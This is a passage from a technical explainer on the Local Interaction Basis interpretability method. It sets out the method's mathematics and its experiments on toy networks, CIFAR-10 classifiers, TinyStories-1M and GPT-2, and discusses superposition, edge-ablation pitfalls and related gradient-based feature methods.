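The features one layer before the end therefore have the same values on every input as the final features, and by the same argument so do the features in every earlier layer. In the global version, f_L is a linear function of each layer's whitened activations, so the argument applies to each layer directly and again gives f_L. The features are unique except for their signs and the choice of basis when eigenvalues repeat. Each feature connects to exactly one feature in the next layer, which is the sparsest graph possible.

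Nonlinear layers break this agreement. Let Jₗ be the Jacobian from one layer's whitened activations to the next layer's, and let Qₗ₊₁ be the Jacobian from the next layer's whitened activations to the final features. Both depend on the input. By the chain rule, the global version computes

Mₗ = average of JₗᵀQₗ₊₁ᵀQₗ₊₁Jₗ.

In the local version, the next layer's features are Λ^(1/2)Vᵀ times its whitened activations. If we ignore the directions already dropped, VΛVᵀ is just Mₗ₊₁, so

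Mₗ = average of JₗᵀMₗ₊₁Jₗ.

The global version multiplies the two sensitivities for each input and then averages the products, while the local version first averages the downstream sensitivity over the dataset and uses that average for every input.

Suppose each layer has one whitened coordinate. On half the inputs, the slope from the first layer to the second is 1 and the slope from the second to the output is 0. On the other half, the first slope is 0 and the second is 1. A change in the first layer never reaches the output, so the global score is 0, but the local score is ½ × ½ = ¼. If both slopes are 1 on the same half of the inputs and 0 on the rest, the global score is ½ and the local score is still ¼.

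Small errors like this can add up over several layers. If a path runs through three layers and all three slopes are 1 on the same 10% of inputs and 0 on the others, its global score is 0.1 and its local score is 0.001. The local version could therefore underrate a computation that the network performs rarely but in many steps. In a transformer, the residual stream should reduce this problem because much of the signal bypasses the nonlinearities between layers.

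In the one-block modular addition network, the two versions needed almost the same number of connections to keep accuracy above 99.9%. Their features were very similar, and neither graph was clearly easier to interpret.

### Fitting a transformer into layers

LIB requires each layer to be a function of only the layer before it. In a transformer, the residual stream bypasses every attention and MLP block, so a block's output alone is not enough to compute what follows. Bushnaq and colleagues solve this by rewriting the network so that every layer carries the residual stream, which doesn't change what the network computes. Just before an attention block, for example, the layer's vector contains both the residual stream and the normalised copy that the block takes as input.

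They also fold the biases, the constants that many layers add, into the weight matrices. They add a coordinate to the activation vector that always equals 1 and put the bias vector c into an extra column of the weights:

[1, 0; c, W] multiplied by (1, a) gives (1, Wa + c).

The constant coordinate also lets LIB subtract the mean by matrix multiplication. LIB leaves this coordinate out of the rotation so that it doesn't mix with the features.

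Layer normalisation causes a different problem, which is that every input feature affects every output feature. This happens because it divides each token's vector by its standard deviation, which depends on every coordinate. With 768 coordinates, that makes about 590,000 connections for a fairly simple operation, and they could hide any modules in the graph. Bushnaq and colleagues split the operation in two. The first step computes the variance and adds it to the vector as a separate feature, and the second divides the other features by the standard deviation. Ignoring the subtraction of the mean, each step needs only about 1,500 connections, half between a coordinate and itself and half between a coordinate and the variance feature. LIB also leaves the variance feature out of its rotations.

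Each block of GPT-2 has six sets of connections in the graph: one for attention, one for the MLP, and two for each of the two layer normalisations.

### Drawing the interaction graph

Once every layer has its features, the next step is to measure how strongly each one affects each feature in the following layer. Bushnaq and colleagues use integrated gradients, which average the slope along a straight path from zero to the actual feature values f. The part of next-layer feature Fᵢ that this method attributes to feature j is

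Aᵢⱼ = fⱼ ∫₀¹ (∂Fᵢ/∂zⱼ at z = αf) dα.

For example, let F = z₁z₂, with z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 3, so F = 6. The slope with respect to z₁ is z₂, which rises from 0 to 3 along the path and averages 1.5. The attribution to z₁ is therefore 2 × 1.5 = 3. The attribution to z₂ is also 3, so the two add up to F. Ablation would instead attribute 6 to each feature, because setting either one to zero removes the whole output.

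Completeness is the requirement that attributions add up to the output. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post defending the choice of integrated gradients, lists it as one of four common requirements, along with giving equivalent functions equal attributions, giving no attribution to features that have no effect, and making attributions for a weighted sum of outputs equal the weighted sum of their attributions. Methods that integrate along various paths meet all four. The post adds a fifth requirement, that when the coordinates are rotated so that the activation vector lies along a single axis, that axis should receive all the attribution. It then sketches a proof that only the straight path satisfies this requirement too. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives four sets of axioms that characterise integrated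 gradients.

Such proofs convince only readers who accept their axioms. One commenter on the post rejected completeness and saw no reason to care about slopes near the baseline. Someone might reject completeness because of cases like z₁z₂, where both features are necessary for the whole output and it isn't obvious that they should share the credit. The reply was that attributions need some limit on their total to count as attributions. This dispute probably matters less for LIB than elsewhere, because the graph needs only a reasonable measure of which connections are strong.

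Apollo Research also had no principled way to choose the baseline. With the biases folded in, the path starts with both the activations and the bias terms at zero, a state the network never enters. Starting from the mean activations would be more realistic, but the next layer's output at the mean input usually differs from its mean output, so the attributions would no longer add up consistently across layers.

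The zero baseline does make the calculation easier. Scaling the activations and biases by the same positive number never switches a ReLU neuron on or off, so the slope is constant along the path and a single gradient can replace the integral. Bushnaq and colleagues found that using a single gradient was also a good approximation for GELU, the smoother function that GPT-2 uses.

To combine inputs, they take the root mean square of the attributions:

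Eᵢⱼ = √((1/n) Σₓ Aᵢⱼ(x)²).

The method uses a root mean square because, as with slopes, positive and negative values would cancel in an ordinary average. In a transformer, it adds up the contributions from all source tokens before squaring, so contributions from different tokens can still cancel. The root mean square also does not preserve completeness over the dataset. An earlier version attributed an overall measure of a feature's size, but the team found examples where positive and negative contributions cancelled. Their code, *rib (LIB)*, still includes a version of this kind, with a warning about known counterexamples.

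A commenter suggested studying individual inputs instead of averaging over a dataset, which may seem to discard useful detail. According to the reply, the direction that matters on a single input is trivially the one in which the activation vector points. Every input would then have its own feature, so the analysis would not show which features the network reuses across inputs.

Measuring a single connection takes less computation with ablation than with integrated gradients, because ablation needs only one forward pass. But to measure all the connections between two layers with d features each, ablation needs about d² forward passes, while integrated gradients need about d backward passes for each point on the path. With 768 features per layer, that is about 590,000 forward passes compared with about 768 backward passes per point.

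The finished graph has a node for every feature and an edge of size Eᵢⱼ for every pair of features in adjacent layers. To test how many edges the network needs, Bushnaq and colleagues remove them from smallest to largest and search for the fewest that keep the accuracy or loss within a chosen limit. Removing the edge from feature j to feature i means recomputing i with j set to zero, while the other features in i's layer still receive j's real value. This can put the network in states it would never normally reach. The count also depends on edge size being a good guide to importance, since otherwise the procedure removes important edges too early.

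They also look for modules, groups of features that interact mainly with one another, using the Leiden algorithm, a standard way to find clusters in graphs. They weight each edge by log(Eᵢⱼ/ε), where ε is the size of the smallest edge needed to maintain high accuracy. The logarithm comes from the degeneracy paper, which estimates how much each connection between two modules reduces their freedom to vary separately. If ε is 0.01, two connections of strength 0.1 count as much as one of strength 1, because log(1/0.01) is twice log(0.1/0.01). The estimate assumes that the connections constrain the modules independently, and the paper presents it as a rough starting point.

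### The cost for GPT-2

The Jacobian step limits how much text LIB can use. For GPT-2 small, it took about 24 hours to process 500 passages (512,000 tokens). At that rate, all 50,000 passages from the activation PCA would have taken about 100 days on one processor.

The global version would take longer still, because each gradient has to pass through all the remaining layers instead of one. The residual stream of TinyStories-1M has only 64 coordinates, compared with 768 in GPT-2, so Bushnaq and colleagues could compute Jacobians for 50,000 passages, or about 10 million tokens. LIB's estimates for the smaller model therefore use about 20 times as much text as those for GPT-2.

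## Experiments comparing the Local Interaction Basis with ordinary PCA

In 2024, Bushnaq and colleagues compared LIB with ordinary PCA on five one-layer transformers trained on modular addition, five small image classifiers and two language models, TinyStories-1M and GPT-2 small. They tested whether LIB's features matter more to later computation, are easier to interpret, and connect to fewer features in the next layer. The networks are all small or old, since GPT-2 dates from 2019 and none of the others has more than about a million parameters.

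### Modular addition

The modular addition networks receive two numbers, x and y, from 0 to 112 and predict the remainder when x + y is divided by 113. Bushnaq and colleagues used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs to train the networks and compute both bases, and kept the rest for testing. The five networks differed only in their random seeds, and all reached 100% accuracy.

This task is useful because earlier researchers had worked out how transformers tend to solve it. The network represents each number as waves, such as cos(2πkx/113), for a few frequencies k. It combines these into waves in x + y and gives each candidate answer c a score made up of terms like cos(2πk(x + y − c)/113). Every term is largest when c is correct. An analyst can therefore break any feature into waves and check whether it contains one frequency or several.

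Bushnaq and colleagues first looked for features that don't affect the rest of the network. In the last layer before the output, PCA returned many of them and LIB returned none. They considered this failure of PCA fairly trivial, because a single matrix maps that layer to the logits, and one could run PCA on the logits instead.

The layer between the attention block and the MLP is a better test, since no single matrix connects it to the output. The researchers inspected the top 25 features of each basis in each network, and reported that 14 of 125 PCA features and 3 of 125 LIB features had incoming connections but no outgoing ones. However, the PCA features they list add up to 15, and six of those come from one network.

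The researchers counted by hand from drawings of the graphs and expected some false positives. A bigger weakness is that LIB ranks features by how strongly the next layer responds to them, so nearly all of its top 25 should have outgoing connections. The count confirms that the algorithm works as designed and that later layers don't use some of PCA's leading directions in a trained network. It is not independent evidence that LIB finds better features.

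Bushnaq and colleagues checked whether each feature tracks a single frequency, which is a more independent test because LIB doesn't optimise for it. They took the top ten features in each of three layers and counted those for which one wave explained more than 90% of the variance.

| Basis | Network 0 | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIB | 14 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 13 |
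| PCA | 16 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 5 |

LIB is ahead by 74 to 68 overall, but PCA is ahead by 63 to 61 in the four networks other than the last. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that LIB had no consistent advantage. They also noted that mixed frequencies are not necessarily a fault in later layers, where there is less reason for frequencies to stay separate.

They then checked whether the clustering algorithm grouped features by frequency. In one network it mostly separated the three main frequencies, 49, 38 and 36. However, they had picked that network because its graph was the simplest of the five, and had adjusted the algorithm's resolution setting to get the result. They found less clear modules in the other networks and judged the procedure unreliable.

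### Animals and vehicles

The image classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each had two hidden layers of 60 neurons, and their accuracies ranged from 46.6% to 48.4%. These classifiers are weak, since logistic regression on the raw pixels reaches 41% and a convolutional network from 2012 reached 87%. Bushnaq and colleagues expected them to rely on simple cues such as hue and brightness.

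In every layer, including the input pixels, one LIB direction accounted for most of the separation between animals and vehicles. AUROC measures this separation as the probability that a randomly chosen animal scores higher than a randomly chosen vehicle (or lower, if the direction points the other way). It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The final layer's direction alone reached 0.932, compared with 0.946 for the network's full output. PCA spread the distinction over several directions.

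This direction is LIB's clearest success in any of the experiments, and LIB probably gets it from PCA on the network's output. LIB's features in the final layer are ordinary principal components. If a classifier is much better at separating animals from vehicles than at naming the exact class, a leading component of its output will tend to separate the two. LIB then finds the direction in each earlier layer that drives this component. PCA on a hidden layer doesn't use the output, so nothing makes it collect the distinction into one direction.

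The animal or vehicle label explained only 54% of the variance along LIB's direction. The rest could have been noise, or the direction could have had a second function. To find out, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the feature's value on each image with its average over images of the same true category. The network's accuracy on the ten-class task rose from 47.6% to 54.6%.

The experiment shows that the network uses this direction to decide between animals and vehicles. The replacement does not make the network a better classifier, because it gives the network the true category, which would be unavailable for a new, unlabelled photograph.

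On its own, the network picks the right category for 88.2% of images. A correct class nearly always requires a correct category, so the network must pick the right class for about 0.476/0.882, or 54%, of the images whose category it gets right. If it did equally well on the other images once given their category, supplying the category every time would raise accuracy to about 54%. The measured accuracy was 54.6%, which suggests that the direction carries almost all of the network's decision about the category and that removing the direction's other variation did little harm.

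The paper does not report this intervention on a PCA direction or on a direction from a simple classifier trained on the labels, and either might have produced a similar gain. The intervention is therefore good evidence that the network uses the direction, but the AUROC comparison is better evidence that LIB isolates it more cleanly than PCA does.

### Interpreting features in GPT-2

In GPT-2's sixth block, the first four LIB directions all track a token's position in the passage, and position explains about 97% of their variance. The first separates the opening token from the rest. The second rises steadily along the passage and the third and fourth follow waves, together forming a helix that other researchers had already noticed in GPT-2. The leading PCA directions are very similar, as expected from the massive activations described earlier, which can dominate a joint ranking too.

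Bushnaq and colleagues could make little sense of the features beyond these four. They looked at passages where a feature's value was highest, lowest and intermediate. Feature 105 was highest on the first token of surnames and brand names, such as "Nugent" and "Tupperware", but many other examples did not fit this description. Feature 109 was highest on the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and on surnames beginning with H, and lowest on the token "cos". These patterns did not explain the examples in between. Of three more features they drew at random, two had no clear interpretation. The third was most negative on words about watching, but this pattern did not hold across the rest of its range.

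PCA's features were about as hard to interpret as LIB's, so the added rotation had not helped. The researchers judged this informally by inspecting examples, and neither they nor independent raters scored the features. They could have missed a modest difference between the two bases, but LIB was supposed to make a language model's features readable, and an improvement that large would have been hard to miss.

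The connections were no easier to interpret. In the attention block, the first two position features connected strongly to most of the outputs, which makes sense because attention often depends on position. The layer normalisation steps had mostly one-to-one connections. The other connections in the attention and MLP blocks were dense, and the clustering algorithm found no modules.

PCA was also a weak baseline on language models. Delisle and Tan compared how well different methods reconstruct GPT-2's activations from 64 numbers per token, leaving out the dominant first component. PCA left 54% of the remaining variance unexplained with the same 64 components for every token, and 36% with the best 64 for each token. A sparse autoencoder left 14%. Good reconstruction does not guarantee interpretable features, but Bushnaq and colleagues also judged sparse autoencoder features easier to interpret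 than LIB's.

The researchers did not compare LIB with individual neurons, which may be a stronger baseline than they assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. On a standard test of subject–verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour.

### The edge-ablation test

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the sparsity of the two bases with the edge-ablation test, which removes the smallest edges first and counts how many must remain to keep the damage within a chosen limit. The basis that needs fewer edges is sparser. A bisection search finds this number, usually in 10 to 20 steps. At each step, every next-layer feature may need its own run, with different inputs set to zero.

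| Network | Limit on the damage | Where LIB needed fewer edges than PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, attention | Accuracy stays above 99.9% | All five networks |
| Modular addition, MLP | Accuracy stays above 99.9% | Three of five networks |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original | Every layer of all five networks |
| TinyStories-1M | Loss rises by less than 0.1 | All attention and MLP layers |
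| GPT-2 small | Loss rises by less than 0.1 | Some early attention layers and most MLP layers |

The CIFAR-10 result is the most consistent. In the network examined most closely, 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough, although two hidden layers of 60 neurons have 3,600 possible edges between them. The attention result for modular addition is weaker evidence than it may seem, because LIB would come out ahead in all five networks about 3% of the time even if the two bases were equally good. The MLP result is no better than chance.

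On GPT-2, the researchers could remove between 80% and 95% of the edges in the attention and MLP layers with either PCA or the Local Interaction Basis (LIB). LIB's advantage was small and noisy. In its announcement, Apollo Research described the result more bluntly than the paper did, saying that sparsity on GPT-2 had not increased at all.

Removing 95% of the edges still leaves a very large graph. Two layers of 768 features have about 590,000 possible edges, so keeping 5% leaves more than 29,000 between one pair of layers. One of the addition networks needed only 133 edges across its attention block. The allowed rise of 0.1 in the loss was also generous, since it increases perplexity by about 10%. Bushnaq and colleagues called this threshold arbitrary and did not claim that the missing edges were unimportant.

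LIB's advantage is more consistent on TinyStories-1M, perhaps because the method works better on smaller models or because it needs more data than it had for GPT-2, where the gradients came from about a twentieth as much text as for TinyStories. Recomputing the TinyStories basis from a much smaller sample would help distinguish these explanations. The researchers chose not to run GPT-2 with more data because even raising the share of removable edges from 80% to 90% would not have made the graph useful to them. That was a reasonable use of effort, but it leaves open how much of GPT-2's poor result is due to noise in the gradient estimates.

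### How edge ablation can mislead

The test does not find the true minimum number of edges, since a small edge can matter more than a large one. The bisection search also assumes that performance keeps falling as more edges are removed. If performance dips and then recovers, the search may stop at the wrong point.

Sorting edges by size may also favour LIB, because an edge's size depends on the scale of the feature that receives it. Unlike PCA, LIB scales each feature according to its importance to later layers, so edges into unimportant features are small and the test removes them early.

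Suppose the next layer has one feature that the output depends on, reached by an edge of size 0.5, and ten features that nothing later uses, each reached by an edge of size 1. The test removes the smallest edge first, which is the essential one, so performance collapses and all 11 edges are counted as necessary. LIB would drop the ten unused features or shrink them almost to nothing, and the count would be one. But the ten extra edges don't affect the output in either basis, and a different removal order would have eliminated them.

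Part of LIB's measured advantage could therefore come from its scaling rather than its choice of directions. Scaling each PCA direction by how strongly the later layers respond to it would test this. The published comparison does not include this version of PCA, so it does not separate the two effects.

The value that replaces a removed feature also matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is arbitrary for a network's components, because there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. LIB partly avoids this problem because its features are centred, so setting one to zero sets it to its average over the dataset. But the average can still be a poor substitute. For example, the model needs GPT-2's dominant first component to have a particular value at each token position. The edge count for GPT-2 may therefore include edges that are needed only because they carry positional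 information, which a different replacement value would have preserved.

Research on circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task, has found that the choice of replacement values can decide the result. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) replaced removed edges with activations from an altered prompt. When it used averages instead, the accuracy of circuits for completing Python documentation fell to zero in two models, while a circuit in a third model still scored 0.92. The results appeared to become more sensitive to this choice as more of the network was removed, and LIB's tests remove most of the network.

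Replacing parts with their averages may also be too lenient a test. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) considers a stricter requirement, that any supposedly irrelevant part can be replaced with values it takes on other inputs. In early experiments, this was much harder to satisfy than replacement with the average. Both LIB and PCA would probably need more edges to meet it.

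Both bases went through the same procedure, so these problems affect the absolute counts more than the comparison between the bases. The scaling problem is the exception, because it can change which basis does better in the comparison.

### The researchers' verdict

Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that LIB was promising on toy models but did not achieve its goal on language models, and they suspected that superposition was the reason. They also described LIB's features on the toy models as more interpretable than PCA's. The animal and vehicle direction supports that claim, but the frequency counts from modular addition do not.

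In its announcement, Apollo Research called the work "mostly a negative result". In its first-year review, Apollo Research (2024) said it still considered the theory useful, but had tried to scale the method to large models before being sure enough of the results on toy models. The team had aimed to develop both a new framework and a technique based on it in about nine months, which made it hard to check the parts separately. The experiments support this assessment, since the modular addition results were already mixed. Studying those results more closely might have shown whether the rotation, the scaling or the clustering was at fault before GPT-2 added further complications.

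### Later work

No independent replication of these experiments appears to have been published by late 2026. The nearest follow-up, *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025), cites LIB and also combines activations with gradients. It uses the empirical neural tangent kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are by comparing the gradients of the network's outputs with respect to its weights.

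The connection to joint PCA is easiest to see for a single weight matrix, where each weight's gradient is again an activation times a backward gradient. If two inputs have activation vectors a and a′ and backward gradients g and g′, that matrix contributes

(aᵀa′)(gᵀg′)

to the kernel. The contribution is large only when both the activations and the gradients are similar. LIB averages activations and gradients separately over the dataset, while the kernel keeps each input's activations paired with its own gradients. Its eigenvectors assign a number to every input instead of giving a direction in activation space.

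Lin tested the kernel on two small networks trained on addition modulo 29. In a network with one hidden layer, the two leading groups of eigenvectors almost completely covered the spaces spanned by the known waves, scoring 27.5 and 26.5 out of 28, compared with about 1.8 for random vectors. In a one-layer transformer, the best groups scored above 3.8 out of 4. However, these scores measure whether a group of eigenvectors spans the right space, which is easier than matching each feature to one frequency, as Bushnaq and colleagues tried to do. One of the groups in the first network was also present before training, because the architecture and the symmetry of the dataset were together enough to produce it.

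Lin compared kernel eigenvectors with PCA on Gemma-3-270M, a small language model. She collected 1,024 short passages from TinyStories and labelled the next word the model predicted with 14 grammatical features, such as whether it was a noun or a plural. For each layer, she computed the top 25 kernel eigenvectors and the top 25 principal components. She used half the passages to select the best match for each grammatical feature and the other half to score it.

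The kernel did better than PCA on 13 of the 14 features. Its AUROC was 0.80 for plural words, compared with 0.72 for PCA, and 0.99 for nouns, compared with 0.96. The exception was third-person forms, where PCA scored 0.86 and the kernel 0.84. The kernel's average advantage was only about 0.03, so PCA was finding most of this information. Lin notes that the results are correlations. She did not change the model's activations to see whether the features affect its predictions. The experiment makes it more plausible that gradients help to find meaningful features in language models, but it does not test LIB's algorithm.

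In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) pursued LIB's other aim, sparse connections, without limiting the number of features to the number of dimensions. They trained one sparse autoencoder on an MLP block's input and another on its output, and penalized the slopes connecting their features. In tests on Pythia language models with 70 million to 410 million parameters, this greatly reduced the number of large slopes and slightly reduced reconstruction quality.

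A language model rated the features about as interpretable as those of ordinary sparse autoencoders. Together with LIB's results on TinyStories-1M, this suggests that making connections sparser does not necessarily make features easier to understand. Sparser connections may still make the computation easier to follow, because each output depends on fewer inputs.

Farnik and colleagues also checked whether slopes predict the effects of larger input changes, which matters for every method that uses Jacobians. They lowered individual input features by 1, where a typical active value was about 2.5. In 97.7% of the feature pairs they tested, the output feature changed by almost exactly the amount its slope predicted. This supports using slopes for MLP blocks, but they did not test attention, where switch-like responses are a greater concern. They also found sparser connections in trained networks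 than in networks with random weights, so the sparsity at least partly reflects what the models learned.

Studying degeneracy in the weights has since led to methods that decompose the weights directly. The method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) searches for weight components that can be removed on some inputs without changing the output, while LIB discards only directions that are unimportant on average over the whole dataset. The newer method's explanation can therefore include a separate component that matters for only a few inputs, even if its average effect is tiny. *interpreting lm parameters*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, applies this approach to a language model.

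## Why the method finds subspaces rather than individual features

Joint PCA reduces a dataset to two matrices, S and M, and networks that use quite different features can produce the same pair. So the matrices can show that a group of directions matters without showing which directions within the group the network uses. Superposition is the simplest example, and it is the suspected reason for LIB's poor results on language models.

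### Three features in a plane

Suppose a layer has two coordinates but represents three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

Each of the three features is present on 10% of inputs, and no two are present together. When feature i is present the activation vector is wᵢ, and when none is present it is zero. The next layer separates the features perfectly because it has one unit for each, Fᵢ = ReLU(2wᵢᵀa − 1), which equals 1 when feature i is present and 0 otherwise.

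The mean activation is zero, so

S = 0.1(w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ + w₃w₃ᵀ) = [0.15, 0; 0, 0.15].

The target has a slope only when a feature is present, and its gradient is then 2wᵢ. This gives

M = 0.1 × 4(w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ + w₃w₃ᵀ) = [0.6, 0; 0, 0.6].

Their product is 0.09 times the identity matrix. Every direction in the plane therefore has a joint score of 0.09, so any two perpendicular directions are a correct answer. Rounding errors or sampling noise determine which pair the software returns. The features aren't perpendicular, so no pair can contain two of them. If one direction is w₁, the other is (0, 1), along which feature 2 has the value 0.87 and feature 3 has −0.87.

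S and M don't determine how many features there are. Five features spaced 72 degrees apart, each present on 6% of inputs and read by units of the same form, produce exactly the same two matrices as the three-feature network. The individual gradients point in three directions in one network and five in the other, but averaging removes this difference.

Small trained networks do arrange features this way. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* studies a network that has to pass five features through two dimensions, and the directions the network learns often form a regular polygon.

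Even when the scores aren't tied, a direction can mix features. If feature 1 is present on 20% of inputs instead of 10%, the scores become 0.24 and 0.09, and the leading direction is w₁. The other direction is still (0, 1), which mixes features 2 and 3.

### Ties without superposition

When features have equal scores, the choice of directions is arbitrary, even if the layer has enough dimensions for all its features. Suppose two independent features, f₁ and f₂, lie on perpendicular axes, and each has variance 1 and affects its own output with a slope of 1. Both have a score of 1. But (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and (f₁ − f₂)/√2 also have variance 1 and a mean squared slope of 1, so joint PCA can return these instead of the original features.

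Near-ties cause almost as much trouble as exact ties. If the true gradient covariance after whitening is [1.01, 0; 0, 1], the correct directions are the two axes, but an error of 0.005 in the off-diagonal entries rotates the estimated directions by 22.5 degrees. Gaps this small are probably common in a large layer. If 768 scores fell by a constant percentage from 1,000 to 1, each would be about 0.9% smaller than the one before.

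The subspace is more reliable than the individual directions within it. If a group of directions has similar scores and a wide gap separates them from the rest, the subspace they span barely moves when the estimates change. Reconstructing the activations from that subspace gives the same result whichever directions are used to span it. Joint PCA can therefore be sound for deciding which part of a layer to keep, even if the individual directions have no meaning.

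### Features used on rare inputs

Averaging also lowers the scores of directions that matter on only a few inputs. Suppose a direction has the value 10 or −10 on one input in 10,000 and zero on the rest, and the target has a slope of 1 along it on those inputs and 0 elsewhere. Its variance is 0.01 and its mean squared slope is 0.0001, so its joint score is 0.000001. A direction that is active on every input, with variance 1 and a constant slope of 0.01, has a score of 0.0001, which is 100 times higher.

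Joint PCA ranks the common direction a hundred times higher, although the rare one produces a hundred times as much output variance (0.01 compared with 0.0001). Rarity counts twice, once in S and once in M, because each matrix averages over all inputs. In a language model, a direction used only for one programming language or one person's name could therefore easily fall below a cutoff.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

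In a more general argument about what interpretability methods find, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) distinguished features of the activations, which describe the statistical structure of a layer's activations, from features of the model, which the network's own computations use. One can define features of the activations by looking for the description of the activations that takes the fewest bits, and features of the model by looking for the description that makes the whole network's causal graph simplest, with few connections and clearly separate modules.

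Chughtai and Bushnaq argued that methods that decompose one layer's activations alone will tend to find features of the activations. Joint PCA also uses information from later layers, so it should have an advantage on their examples. It works on the x² network, where the gradients identify the one direction that matters, but it does less well on the other examples.

For example, a model might compute a function of two inputs, x and y, which always fall on a complicated curve. The model treats the inputs as independent and doesn't use the curve, but someone who studies its activations will find the curve and may think it important. Gradients help if the pattern involves a variable that the model doesn't use. The gradient with respect to such a variable is zero, so the variable never appears in a reading vector, although it can appear in a writing vector if it varies together with something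 the model does use.

If the model uses both variables, gradients may not help separate them. Suppose x and y each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the next layer uses each one separately with a slope of 1. M is then the identity matrix, so joint PCA, like ordinary PCA, finds x + y with a score of 1.9 and x − y with a score of 0.1. Both combinations come entirely from the correlation in the data, and neither plays any part in the network's computation.

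Adding activations from another layer doesn't fix this either. A commenter gave the example of an MLP that only rotates the plane containing the curve. A transcoder, a sparse dictionary trained to predict a block's output from its input, would still break the curve into many small features. The post's authors agreed.

Another example is a curve that winds through a ten-dimensional space. A sparse autoencoder with 500 features might assign each one to a short piece of the curve, but the model might use only 100 features, spaced coarsely along most of the curve and finely on a few important stretches. The individual gradients show where along the curve the model's response changes, but joint PCA averages them and returns at most ten directions. It could therefore show which of the ten dimensions matter but not recover the model's 100 features.

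A larger sparse autoencoder wouldn't recover the individual features either. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows that widening a sparse autoencoder refines its categories until every ray of data has its own category. The number of features found therefore depends partly on dictionary size. Joint PCA avoids this splitting only because the layer's dimension limits how many directions PCA can return.

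Joint PCA also has trouble with the earlier example of coloured shapes. There, a sparse autoencoder tends to learn one feature for each of the four combinations, because a blue square then activates one feature instead of two. Let c be 1 for blue and −1 for red, let s be 1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and let all four combinations be equally common. The activation vector is (c, s), so S is the identity matrix.

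If the next layer has a slope of 2 for colour and 1 for shape, the scores are 4 and 1, and joint PCA recovers colour and shape exactly. If both slopes are 1, M is the identity matrix and all directions get the same score. M is also the identity matrix if the next layer instead has four units of the form ReLU(±c ± s − 1), each of which responds to a single combination of colour and shape. Only one unit has a nonzero slope on each input, and M averages over the four combinations. S is the same too, so joint PCA can't distinguish this network from the one with both slopes equal to 1.

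Sparsity can also favour separate features over combinations when several features are active at once, as one of the post's authors pointed out. For example, three colours and three shapes present together make nine combinations but only six separate features. But the model might still use the combinations, so the sparser description isn't necessarily the right one.

Gradients probably help most with the post's example of many small circuits in superposition, because they remove the dimensions that can't affect the output. The remaining dimensions still hold far more results than joint PCA can return, so this is a much larger version of the three-feature problem. An analyst might not notice that the recovered directions were wrong, because the directions would partly align with the circuits' subspaces, and the inputs that activate them most strongly could still seem to have something in common.

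These results support Chughtai and Bushnaq's doubt that any public method could handle all their examples in its basic form, even if it used information from several layers.

### Are features of the activations good enough?

Several commenters accepted the examples but thought the post's conclusion too strong. One argued that sparse autoencoders are valuable mainly because they find concepts people can understand, and that knowing a model represents "red square" is useful even if later layers read colour and shape separately. An analyst could then add up the downstream effects of "red square" and "red circle" to find the effect of "red".

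The authors replied that the same defence applies to individual neurons. Neurons describe the activations perfectly, and one could in principle combine them into the model's features by studying later computation. But finding those combinations is the whole task. The critic answered that neurons, unlike sparse autoencoder features, don't show which human concepts are present. This seems a fair reply if the goal is to know what information a layer contains, but a weaker one for predicting how the network will behave on unfamiliar inputs, because that depends on the computation.

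Another commenter suggested checking features by intervention. If removing a feature or adding more of it changes the output as expected, the model probably uses it, and researchers could use such checks to search for better methods. However, a direction close to a real feature does almost as well on this test. For a linear output, a unit vector whose cosine with the true direction is 0.9 produces 90% of the effect. Researchers also often don't know what the correct output after an intervention would be.

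Even a successful intervention may not identify a unique feature. Functional Component Analysis, a 2025 method, looks for projections of a layer's activations that are sufficient on their own to produce a behaviour. *Discovering Functionally Sufficient Projections with Functional Component Analysis* applies the method to small synthetic MLPs and finds several mutually orthogonal projections that each produce the same behaviour. A researcher who found only one of them might wrongly conclude that it is necessary for the behaviour.

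Redundancy is one way this can happen. Suppose two coordinates always have the same value x, and a network answers "yes" when their sum is positive. Either coordinate alone is enough to preserve every answer. With the sum as its target, joint PCA returns the single direction (1, 1)/√2, which correctly describes the normal computation but doesn't show that one coordinate would be enough.

### Gradient sparse autoencoders

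Two of joint PCA's limits come from averaging over inputs and from returning no more directions than the layer has dimensions. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Features that Make a Difference*, introduced a sparse autoencoder that uses gradients without either limit. It starts from the TopK sparse autoencoder, which keeps only the k most active features for each token and rebuilds the activation vector from them. The gradient version instead keeps the k features with the largest values of

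zᵢ(1 + β|dᵢᵀ∇L|),

where zᵢ is the feature's activation, dᵢ is its direction in activation space, ∇L is the gradient of the model's loss, and β sets the weight of the gradient term. The product zᵢ|dᵢᵀ∇L| estimates how much the loss would change if the feature were absent.

Olmo and colleagues set β to 100,000 because the slopes are tiny. A feature with activation 4 and slope 0.00001 scores 4 × (1 + 1) = 8, while one with activation 2 and slope 0.00005 scores 2 × (1 + 5) = 12, so the second ranks higher despite being half as active. Training still minimises the reconstruction error, but each example updates only the selected features, so the dictionary gradually shifts towards directions that affect the loss.

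Before training these autoencoders, Olmo and colleagues tested whether gradients contain useful information about GPT-2. They added random changes to its activations and found that the size of a change poorly predicted its effect on the loss, which could vary by up to three orders of magnitude depending on the direction. Gradients predicted the effect much better, especially for small changes and in later layers.

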